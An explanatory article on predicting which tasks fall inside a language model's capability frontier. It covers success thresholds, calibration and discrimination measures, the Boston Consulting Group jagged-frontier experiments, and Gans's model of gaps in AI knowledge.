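# Predicting whether a task lies within an AI model's abilities, and why fluent output does not show it

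## What a capability frontier is, and what it means to predict a task's side of it

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do one professional task well and fail at another that looks just as hard. The model's capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks it does well enough and those it does not. Predicting a task's side of the frontier means judging, before anyone relies on the result, whether the model will do that task well enough. This is important in advisory work such as consulting, law, tax and finance, because a wrong recommendation can read just like a right one and clients often cannot easily check the advice themselves.

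Every model has a capability frontier, including weak models. The phrase "frontier AI", common in regulation, refers instead to the most capable models in existence, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition.

### Tasks, standards and thresholds

A task is a kind of work, such as analysing a company's brands. A task instance is one concrete case of that work, such as analysing three particular brands using a given spreadsheet and set of interviews. People ask whether a model can do brand analysis in general, but the model only runs on instances, and two instances of the same task can require quite different things.

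The standard is the quality an output must reach to count as a success. Somebody has to set it before seeing the output, because a reader who has already seen a polished answer will be tempted to adjust the standard to fit it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three models of the 2024 generation. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but picked the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, in only 56.3%. Whether these models "can do" the scenarios depends on which of those two standards is used.

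The success probability is the chance that a given model, with a given prompt and given tools, meets the standard on an instance. It is a probability because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, estimate it by running the same task several times, scoring each run 1 or 0, and taking the mean. A few runs give only a rough estimate. A model with a success probability of 70% will pass three runs out of three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and a tester who stopped there might well conclude that it never fails.

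Turning a probability into a frontier also requires choosing a threshold. Suppose a model meets the standard for a task 70% of the time. The task is inside the model's frontier if the threshold is 50%, but outside it if the threshold is 90%. *BRIDGE* (2026) measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take a person. The leading models it covers reach 50% success on tasks of about two hours, but 80% success only on tasks of about 40 minutes.

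There is no natural threshold for the frontier, so researchers choose one that suits their purpose. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of how a model's reasoning goes wrong, defines the frontier as the band of difficulty levels at which a model solves between 30% and 90% of a set of logic puzzles. The paper describes this rule as ad hoc, chosen to provide both successes and failures to compare. The same difficulty level was comfortable for one model and too hard for another, so a frontier always belongs to a particular model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which concerns how models learn to reason, counts a task as feasible once its success probability clears some margin above zero. Tasks with a negligible chance of success form a separate group, and an unstable region lies between the two. This scheme is sensible for studying training, but a tax adviser could not work with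 it because a task can count as feasible even if the model usually fails at it.

A user's threshold should be lower when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of when people should adopt AI tools, combines both considerations in a single "stakes" parameter. A firm could therefore reasonably count a first list of ideas as inside the frontier at 50% reliability but require 99% for a tax opinion.

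### Where the words come from

The image of a jagged edge entered this literature in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper on an experiment at the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI creates a "jagged technological frontier", where some tasks are easy for AI and others that seem similarly difficult are beyond it.

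On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a social media post. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange. Karpathy coined "jagged intelligence", as The Indian Express and other press accounts say, but the image of jaggedness is at least ten months older.

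The frontier is jagged relative to how difficult tasks are for people. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one kind of skill in humans can often predict ability at similar skills, but in AI systems it does not. The 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* likewise describes jaggedness as a departure from expectations based on human capabilities. When tasks are ordered by how hard people find them, the model's successes and failures are interleaved. Ordering them by the model's own success probability would make the frontier a single cutoff by definition, but nobody can see that order beforehand. Predicting a task's side of the frontier therefore requires finding something observable in advance that tracks the model's order better than human difficulty does.

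### The model alone, or a person with the model

People use two definitions of the frontier and switch between them. Under the model-alone definition, a task is inside the frontier if the model meets the standard often enough by itself. Under the person-with-model definition, it is inside if people who use the model do better than people who don't.

The 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues describes the frontier in two ways: by what the model can do alone and by how well a person performs with it. The abstract refers to tasks that are "easily done by AI", while the introduction refers to tasks that humans perform better or worse when using AI. The journal version uses the second description, even in its abstract. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarised the study when it was published, again describes the frontier by the quality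 of the AI's own output.

The way the researchers chose their tasks adds to the confusion. They placed a task inside the frontier after testing that the model could produce useful, high-quality output from straightforward prompts. For a task outside it, they built a case in which the model would reach the wrong conclusion if given only the instructions and files. They therefore sorted the tasks largely by what the model did alone, but then measured the effect on people.

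The two definitions do not always agree. When Bean and colleagues gave their three models to members of the public, the participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, against 94.9% for the models alone. They also did worse than a control group free to use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. By that standard, the scenarios are inside the frontier for the model alone and outside it for a person with the model. Performance fell partly because some participants left out symptoms and partly because some did not take up correct suggestions in the conversation.

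An AI can also fail a task by itself and still help people do it better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, describes a study in which people classified images of birds after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, which would fail a threshold of 80%, but it raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90%. The same study kept the AI's accuracy at 73% for a second task, spotting fake hotel reviews. There, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, which was still lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

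Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when people with AI beat people alone, and synergy when they also beat the AI alone. On average, their experiments showed augmentation (effect size 0.64, medium to large) but no synergy (−0.23). The person-with-model definition requires only augmentation, so a task can count as inside the frontier even where the person makes the output worse than what the AI would produce alone.

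The person-with-model definition sometimes doesn't place a task on either side of the frontier. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial, physicians with an LLM had a median score of 76% per case, and physicians without one had 74%. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial doesn't establish whether the LLM raised or lowered scores.

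The person-with-model definition suits a firm whose staff will use the model anyway, because the firm wants to know what happens to their work. But under that definition, whether a task is inside the frontier depends on who the people are, what they would have done otherwise, and how well they can tell good output from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that this last ability explains the bird result, since people who are better than the AI at a job may also be better at deciding when to trust it. Someone who wants to know whether people have that ability cannot build it into the definition of the frontier. It is cleaner to use "inside the frontier" only for what the model does alone, and to measure people's judgement of its output separately.

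### Before the run, after reading, after checking

Suppose a consultant wants a model to analyse a client's brands. Before the model runs, she has the brief, the spreadsheet, the interview notes and perhaps some memory of how the model did on similar jobs. After reading the output, she also knows the report's argument and its fluency, meaning the grammar, structure, formatting and confident tone that a reader can see without checking the content. She can then verify the report by comparing its content with evidence independent of the output, for instance by recomputing the figures and going back to the interviews; rereading the report does not count.

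She can judge whether the task is inside the frontier before running the model, after reading its output, or after verifying that output. Only the judgement before the run is a prediction in the full sense. Once she has verified the output, she is measuring the model's success, and verification may have taken as many hours as the model saved her. Judging after reading feels like checking, but it uses no outside evidence.

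Researchers have made the same distinction for models that judge themselves. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) separates P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer, from P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extend the distinction to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. They define the probability that an agent succeeds on a task given the available information, and they vary that information, which is either the task and the existing code, a partly finished attempt, or the finished attempt.

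More information can make an estimate less accurate, as it did in one of their software tasks, chosen as an illustration. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any attempt, the agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of an external setting that it had no way to look up. The estimate rose to 82% when there was a finished, plausible-looking patch to review, but the patch failed.

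The consulting experiment fits the same scheme. The researchers knew which side their tasks were on because they had run the model and knew the right answer. The consultants had only the task and the model's output. In the journal version, the researchers acknowledge that the boundary can be "hard ex ante" for workers to grasp.

### Calibration and discrimination

A prediction made at any of these moments is usually a number, and it can be good in two separate ways.

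Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. Of the tasks given an 80% chance of success, about 80% should succeed. The usual measure, which Rabanser and colleagues also use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. An error of 0 is perfect.

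Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures. Its measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only strict wins, which gives the same result when there are no ties. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

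Now suppose a model gives a confidence of 70% on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 70 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the confidences are tied in all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a success and a failure. A user can expect about 30 failures but can't use the confidences to predict which tasks will fail.

A model can also rank its successes above its failures perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose another model attaches 99% to each of its 70 successes and 98% to each of its 30 failures. It is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 98.7% against a success rate of 70%, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who sets the threshold at 98.5% will catch every failure. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and ranking in one number, which is misleading here. It is 0.21 for the constant 70% prediction and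 about 0.29 for the model that ranks perfectly, so the lower, better score goes to the prediction that cannot separate successes from failures.

For deciding which tasks to hand over, discrimination is harder to get than calibration. Anyone with a record of past outcomes can fix calibration by rescaling the predicted probabilities; in one case that Kaddour and colleagues report, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't produce a ranking if every task has the same predicted probability. Real models can also have some discrimination despite poor calibration. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about its own success, but most still ranked their successes above their failures better than chance.

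The word "calibration" can be used for what is actually discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. In his economic model, Gans compares an AI tool to a bridge with short, safe spans of 2 metres and long, dangerous ones of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average a walker experiences is 6.8 metres. If she will accept at most 6 metres and cannot see the pylons, she should stay off the bridge. If she can see them, she can use the short spans and skip the rest. Gans calls this second walker calibrated, but she benefits from being able to tell the spans apart.

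The model, as well as the predictor, limits how much discrimination is possible. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 of 100 task instances. It might have a 70% chance of success on every instance, or it might be certain to succeed on 70 and certain to fail on the other 30. In the first case, which instances fail is random, so no predictor can have an expected AUROC above 0.5. In the second, a perfect predictor is possible in principle. Running each instance repeatedly can distinguish the two cases, but running each once cannot. Rabanser and colleagues compute a consistency score, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task over its repeated runs. The score is 0.16 in the first case and 1 in the second.

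## The consulting experiment that introduced the jagged frontier

A randomised experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in the spring of 2023 introduced the idea of a jagged frontier. Consultants with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, did better work than those without it when developing a new shoe, but were more likely to give the wrong answer to a business case about a company's brands. The evidence is strong for those two assignments, but whether it helps predict which side of the frontier other tasks fall on depends on how the researchers chose the assignments.

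### Two assignments, three groups

Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants, about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants. The participants had good reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told supervisors who had finished in the top 20%.

The researchers gave 385 of the consultants a product-development project and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively. Consultants in the AI groups didn't have to use GPT-4, but 97.6% used it at least once.

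In the product project, consultants had 90 minutes to complete 18 tasks for a fictional footwear company. They had to come up with ten ideas for a shoe in a neglected market, pick the best, divide the market into segments, write slogans and a press release, and finally outline a 2,500-word article about the process. Business school students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

In the business case, consultants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words to the chief executive of another fictional company, Kleding. The memo had to recommend which one of his three brands he should invest in to increase revenue, and what he should do with it. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. Only one brand was the correct choice, and BCG consultants marked each memo right or wrong. Separate graders rated how coherent and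 persuasive each memo was.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: mean quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: mean coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

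### The gains on the shoe project

GPT-4 raised the quality of the shoe work by 32%, the number of tasks completed by 12%, and speed by 25%, averaged over the two AI groups. The better-known quality figure of "more than 40%" comes from the 2023 working paper, in which two people graded each answer instead of three.

Clean prose alone might have impressed the graders, so the researchers controlled for spelling and grammar errors, which hardly changed the gain. They also had design students with footwear experience regrade all 18 tasks without knowing who had used AI, and the gains were slightly larger. These checks make it unlikely that the improvement was only cosmetic, though the grades are still a matter of opinion because no shoe idea is objectively correct.

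Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. Harvard Business School reports that consultants who scored in the lower half at baseline improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. Some of this difference is probably an artefact, because both figures compare people's scores with their own baseline, and a group selected for low scores on one test tends to do better on the next even without help.

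Many consultants hardly edited what GPT-4 gave them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the most similar response in that person's chat log, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average was about 0.87, which a person could get by changing only a few words. On the shoe project, people who copied more also got higher grades, and the group given the prompting overview copied more than the group without it. The researchers could not tell whether people who copied had stopped thinking or had worked on their prompts until the response was good.

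Consultants with GPT-4 produced better lists of shoe ideas, but their lists were more alike, a drawback the grades did not capture. A firm that wanted one good list would still call the task a success, but a firm that wanted fifty consultants to explore different markets might not.

### The losses on the brand case

On the brand case, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average. The abstract of the journal version gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop, from 84.5% to about 65%, is about 23%. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it is safe to conclude that access to GPT-4 caused the extra errors.

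The group that received the prompting overview did 10.6 points worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, a difference significant only at the 10% level. This is weak evidence that the overview did harm, but it makes a benefit very unlikely.

Time pressure doesn't explain the errors either. Consultants could submit whenever they liked within the hour, and those with GPT-4 and the overview did so after 26 minutes on average, so they had time to go back to the interviews.

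According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews, and consultants trusted its analysis. This is plausible, and the working paper likewise describes people who did badly as having adopted the output blindly. But the experiment measured copying only for the shoe project, not the brand case, so the evidence that over-reliance caused the poor results is less direct than the evidence that GPT-4 did harm.

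### How the researchers found a case that GPT-4 would fail

Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted the brand case from one that BCG uses in job interviews. They designed it so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would fail, and settled on the final version "after several iterations". In that version, the spreadsheet looks complete and suggests one conclusion, but details in the interview notes, read together with the figures, lead to a different one. The researchers also pretested the shoe tasks and revised them several times.

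The researchers found by trial whether each task lay inside or outside the frontier. They had difficulty writing a case that GPT-4 would fail, because the model was more capable than they expected. If they had known a rule for predicting its failures, they could have written such a case at the first attempt.

The researchers suspected that GPT-4 would fail when decisive facts in the interviews contradicted the impression given by the spreadsheet. This could be the start of a prediction rule, but testing it would require knowing how many earlier drafts of the case had the same feature and how many of those GPT-4 solved anyway. If it solved most of them, the feature is a poor predictor, even though the final case has it. Neither version of the paper gives these numbers.

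Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that their preregistration, the plan they filed before the experiment, contained neither the concept of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. It committed them to a way of measuring and analysing the consultants' performance, but not to any public forecast of which tasks would go well.

They also don't report how often GPT-4 solved the brand case by itself. In pretesting, the case could have been classed as "outside" the frontier whether GPT-4 got it wrong every time or got it right on two runs out of five.

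The baseline exercise shows how little one can infer about similar tasks. Before the brand case, the same consultants wrote a memo on whether Kleding should focus on its own stores, franchise stores or online sales. This exercise also came with a spreadsheet and interviews, and to a manager it would look like the same kind of task. But the consultants did it without AI, so the results don't show which side of the frontier it was on.

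For the frontier to be jagged, tasks on different sides of it must also look equally hard to people. The researchers designed the two assignments to be comparably complex, and a senior partner at BCG said that they resembled consultants' daily work. But the researchers report no ratings of difficulty, and the scores don't show whether the assignments were equally hard, since an average grade of 4.4 out of 10 for the shoe work is not comparable with 84.5% correct answers on the case. The experiment shows that GPT-4 helped with some realistic consulting work and made other work worse, but only the designers' judgement supports the claim that the two kinds were equally difficult for people.

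### Why one case cannot give a share

The experiment had 18 tasks inside the frontier and one outside, but these counts don't show that most consulting work is inside. The 18 tasks are steps in a single project, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 could do it, and they kept revising the outside task until GPT-4 couldn't do it. They could have written five of each, which would have changed the ratio without any change in GPT-4 or in consulting.

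The large number of participants doesn't help with this problem. With 373 consultants, the researchers could measure GPT-4's effect on the brand case fairly precisely, but they still had a sample of one case. Testing ten times as many consultants on Kleding would have made that measurement more precise without showing how GPT-4 affects work for other clients.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the single task outside the frontier "an inherent limitation". They defend its relevance with a survey of 11 BCG managing directors and partners, who confirmed that the skills it tests are important in recruitment and on the job. The survey gives a good reason to care about the case, but it doesn't show how often a real project depends on a few interview remarks that overturn the obvious reading of the data. This could be common in consulting, since clients presumably hire consultants for more than the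 obvious reading, or it could be rare. Estimating the share of such projects would require drawing tasks from a list of real work before anyone had seen how the model did on them.

The experiment shows that at least one realistic task lies outside the frontier, and that skilled people can work on such a task without noticing that it does. This helps a firm decide whether to check AI-assisted advice, but it isn't enough to decide how many checkers to hire.

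### Wrong memos that read better than right ones

The researchers judged the shoe project by graders' opinions and the brand case by correctness. But they collected opinions on the brand memos too, so those memos can also be judged by the softer standard.

Two sets of graders rated each memo from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence of reasoning. One set was BCG consultants who had not taken part, and the other was business school students with grading experience. Nobody told them which brand was correct, so they were in much the same position as a client. GPT-4 raised their ratings by 18%, and GPT-4 with the overview raised them by 25%. These gains are not far below the 30% and 34% on the shoe project. If the researchers had graded the brand case only by how well the memos read, they would have placed it inside the frontier.

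One reason is that GPT-4 could do part of the case well. Consultants had to propose actions for whichever brand they picked, right or wrong, and the researchers describe the persuasive part of the assignment as inside the frontier. One consultant quoted in the working paper separated the two parts, working out the recommendation alone, then giving GPT-4 a list of supporting facts and asking it to write the memo to the chief executive. GPT-4 could presumably have written an equally smooth memo for either of the other brands.

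The more striking comparison is between wrong memos written with AI and right memos written without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated AI's effect on ratings separately for wrong and right memos. Wrong memos written without AI had a mean rating of 5.33, and GPT-4 added 1.78 points, or 1.45 with the overview. Adding the estimated effects to the mean ratings of the unaided memos gives these approximate ratings, with the number of memos in brackets.

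| | Wrong brand | Right brand |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.33 (20) | 5.95 (109) |
| GPT-4 | 7.10 (35) | 6.68 (83) |
| GPT-4 with overview | 6.77 (50) | 7.45 (75) |

Memos that recommended the wrong brand scored about 6.8 to 7.1 when written with AI, roughly a point higher than the 5.95 for correct memos written without it. A client who received one of each and trusted the better-argued memo would tend to choose the wrong brand. In the group with GPT-4 but no overview, wrong memos scored higher than correct ones, though that difference may well be noise.

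The paper doesn't report the AI-aided figures in this form, but they can be checked against each group's mean rating. Averaging the estimates for right and wrong memos, weighted by the number of each, gives 6.80 for the GPT-4 group and 7.18 for the group with the overview. The actual means are 6.90 and 7.33, so the estimates are slightly too low on average. They can't match the raw ratings exactly because they add regression coefficients to a raw mean, and the regression also adjusts for things like a consultant's rating on the baseline memo.

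The small numbers are a more serious problem. There were only 105 wrong memos, only 20 of them by consultants without AI, so the estimated effects are imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.0 to 2.9 points with the overview and from 0.2 to 3.4 without it. At the lower ends, the wrong AI-aided memos would rate only about 5.4 or 5.5, below the right unaided ones. The effects in the working paper, which used a slightly different regression, are smaller, at 1.34 and 1.57, and significant only at the 10% level. With those effects, the wrong AI-aided memos would still rate 6.7 to 6.9. The researchers don't report a direct comparison between the wrong AI-aided memos and the 109 right unaided ones, which would not depend on the 20 wrong unaided memos.

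It is also hard to say how much of the difference GPT-4 caused. The researchers assigned consultants to groups at random, but GPT-4 then partly determined whose memos were wrong. If the 244 consultants with AI had made errors at the same rate as the group without it, about 38 would have picked the wrong brand. Instead 85 did, so roughly 47 of them would probably have been right without AI. Those 47 may be stronger consultants than the 20 who went wrong unaided, and stronger consultants may write better memos anyway. Adjusting for the baseline rating reduces this problem but can't remove it.

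The safest conclusion to draw from these ratings is probably that, with GPT-4 available, a persuasive memo gave a client poor evidence that its author had chosen the right brand. This holds whether the wrong memos read well because GPT-4 polished them or because it misled good writers. It also depends less on the 20 wrong memos written without GPT-4.

### A second experiment, with the opposite result

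In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. The consultants who used ChatGPT did better than those who did not.

Most of these consultants had no coding experience, and the researchers chose tasks that BCG would normally assign to a specialist. BCG data scientists and a research team at OpenAI developed three such tasks, one each in coding, statistical understanding and prediction. Each consultant was given two tasks and had 90 minutes for each. The treatment group had access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT and received 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group received 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

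Wiles and colleagues compared the consultants' work with that of data scientists who did not use AI. Consultants with ChatGPT beat the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, but not on prediction. The abstract gives the sample as 573 consultants, but 986 took part in some form and 487 submitted work. The measured gains could be somewhat too high or too low if the people who dropped out differed between the two groups.

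The brand case is outside the frontier under both definitions. The data science tasks are outside it under the model-alone definition but inside it under the person-with-model definition. A firm could therefore predict perfectly what the model can do alone and still not know whether its staff will do better or worse with it.

The consultants' own skill probably explains part of the contrast. On the brand case, 84.5% were right without help, so GPT-4 could have raised the score by at most 15.5 points but could have lowered it by far more. On the data science tasks, people with little relevant skill had a lot to gain. GPT-4 misled many consultants on the brand case even though they were good at it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if, as Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

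The way the model fails may also matter. Wiles and colleagues chose problems that ChatGPT could work on and explain well but that required human input at several steps, so a consultant could not solve them by copying one response. On the brand case, GPT-4 could supply a complete recommendation, and nothing forced the consultant to look further. Neither experiment tests this explanation, since neither varied the kind of failure while keeping the rest of the task the same.

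The data science experiment also tested whether people can tell what the model is able to do. Before starting, participants looked at a series of questions and predicted whether GPT-4 would answer each one correctly. After the experiment, the consultants who had spent up to three hours working with ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which types of problems it could solve, and they were more overconfident about its abilities. One possible reason is that they had succeeded at tasks ChatGPT could not do alone and gave it credit for their own contribution.

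Using ChatGPT did not teach the consultants data science. The treatment group did no better than the control group when later answering technical questions without it. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while a person is wearing it. A consultant who needs ChatGPT to produce an analysis may therefore be unable to check that analysis without it.

### Whether later models solve the brand case

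The consultants used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, and much more capable models have appeared since. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that a task "may move inside with the release of a new model". The brand case could easily have moved inside the frontier by now, but they report no new test of it, and nobody else appears to have published one.

Outsiders would find it hard to run the test because the working paper prints the instructions for the case but not the spreadsheet or the interviews, which contain the decisive facts. They could write a similar case, but a model's result on it would not establish whether the model can solve the original. With the original files, they could run the test at little cost by giving each model the brand case many times, counting how often it picks the right brand, and doing the same for the distribution-channel case that the consultants did without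 AI.

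## Why similar tasks fall on different sides

The consulting experiment showed that realistic tasks can fall on either side of the frontier, but not why. Gans attributes this to gaps in what a model has learned, and works out what those gaps mean for a user who cannot see them. Other researchers study what training rewards and how a network uses what it has learned.

### Tasks on a line

Gans places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together, and gives each task a single number as its correct answer. The answers vary along the line as a Brownian motion, a kind of continuous random walk. The difference between the answers to two tasks follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Nearby tasks therefore have similar answers, and the further apart two tasks are, the less well one answer predicts the other.

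The AI has the right answer at certain points on the line. These points lie at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. For a task x between two neighbouring known points a and b, the AI's best estimate lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. The expected squared error of that estimate is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Suppose the known points are at 0, 2 and 10. In the middle of the short gap, at x = 1, the error is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. In the middle of the long gap, at x = 6, it is 4 × 4/8 = 2.

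We can convert these errors into success probabilities by setting a standard for success. If an answer counts as a success when it is within 1 unit of the truth, the AI succeeds about 84% of the time at x = 1 and 52% of the time at x = 6. With a threshold of 70%, the task at x = 1 is inside the frontier and the task at x = 6 is outside. A user who cannot see the known points cannot tell which task is inside.

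### Why tasks land in long gaps

When points lie at random on a line, with an average of λ per unit of length, the gaps between them have a mean length of 1/λ. But a random task is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

A random task's chance of landing in a gap is proportional to the gap's length X, so the gap around it has mean length E[X²]/E[X]. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, for which E[X] = 1/λ and E[X²] = 2/λ². The mean gap around a task is therefore 2/λ, twice the ordinary mean. Measuring outward from the task gives the same answer, because the nearest known points on the left and right are each 1/λ away on average.

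The spans of Gans's bridge alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so their average length is 5 metres. A walker spends 80% of her time on the long spans, so the same effect raises the average for her to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

The average error within a gap of length X is X/6. A random task therefore has a mean error of 1/(3λ), whereas a test with one question per gap would show only 1/(6λ). Gans argues that a firm could adopt an AI tool because of such a test and then find that its staff are worse off relying on it. In his model, this happens whenever the tool's test result beats the firm's requirement by less than a factor of two.

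### Deciding with and without a map

Gans assigns a value of 1 − σ²(x)/q to using the AI on task x, and a value of 0 to not using it. Here σ²(x) is the AI's expected error on the task, and q is the largest expected error at which using the AI is still worthwhile. The threshold q is low when mistakes are harmful or hard to catch.

Users who cannot see the gaps have to rely on the AI for every task or for none. Relying on it for every task has an average value of 1 − 1/(3λq), so they should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). Gans combines coverage and stakes in one reliability index, R = 3λq, so the threshold for adoption is R = 1.

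Users with a map of the AI's reliability can do better, because they can use the AI only where σ²(x) is no greater than q. The values below are calculated from Gans's formulas, where 1 is the value of an AI that never makes errors. Each row doubles the density of known points and keeps the stakes the same.

| Reliability index R | Tasks where using the AI does net harm | Value without a map | Value with a map |
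|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At R = 1, users without a map gain nothing from the AI, while users with one get about a third of the value of a perfect tool. At R = 4, the map adds almost nothing. Predicting which side of the frontier a task falls on is therefore most useful when the AI is almost good enough to use for everything.

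The table assumes that harm is proportional to the squared error. Gans also considers users for whom large errors are disproportionately harmful, as they might be in law or tax. Those users can prefer an AI with a higher average error if it has fewer very long gaps.

### Why users learn the map slowly

Users in Gans's model can learn the map by checking outputs. Each check gives a noisy measure of the AI's reliability on one task, from which the user infers its reliability on similar tasks. Gans derives what he calls "a speed limit on mastery" for a user who always tests the task she is least certain about. After t tests, her largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ measures how much t tests can reveal about the whole map.

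When tasks can vary in more ways, γ grows faster and this ceiling falls more slowly. Under one of the standard assumptions Gans considers, that the map is fairly rough (a Matérn kernel of smoothness ½), halving the ceiling takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks vary in one dimension and about 2,000 times as many if they vary in ten.

The ceiling on remaining uncertainty guarantees that users learn at least this fast, but they might learn much faster. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that people learn slowly when AI does open-ended advisory work and more quickly when it does a narrow job with fixed templates.

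Gans's "abstention trap" is a more convincing explanation for slow learning. People who distrust an AI on some kind of task stop using it for such tasks, so they don't find out when a new version can do them. A tax adviser who gave up on AI for cross-border cases two years ago may still be avoiding it for work it now does well.

Real users may also learn less well than Gans assumes. He assumes they always draw the right conclusions from what they see, but in the data science experiment at BCG, consultants who had worked with ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve.

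### How realistic the assumptions are

Gans's paper contains no data, so its conclusions depend on how well its assumptions describe real tasks and models.

Putting tasks on a line is a serious simplification. Gans shows that the inspection paradox also holds in more dimensions, where tasks are more likely to land in large empty regions, although the error formula does not carry over. Another problem is that moving a task a short distance on his line changes its expected error by at most that distance, so a tiny change cannot make a reliable answer unreliable. Yet Gans starts from the observation that small changes in wording can do this.

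His model can explain such cases only if tasks that look close together to people are far apart for the AI. BCG's brand case may have been like this, since it resembled ordinary casework but the decisive facts were in the interviews. A single line cannot represent both the distance people see and the distance for the AI, and the difference between the two is a large part of why the frontier is jagged.

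The inspection paradox depends less on coverage being random. For any spacing of the known points, the mean length of the gap containing a task is (1 + CV²)/λ, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Even spacing gives 1/λ, and random points give 2/λ. On the bridge, the CV is 3/5, so the walker's average gap is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. A few very long gaps can make the factor 1 + CV² much larger than 2.

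How well the training data actually covers a task also depends on what developers choose to include. According to personal notes on Karpathy's views, he attributes GPT-4's improvement at chess largely to somebody at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data. This is a second-hand anecdote, but if it is right, someone who knew the training data could have predicted the improvement, while an outsider might have attributed it to a larger model.

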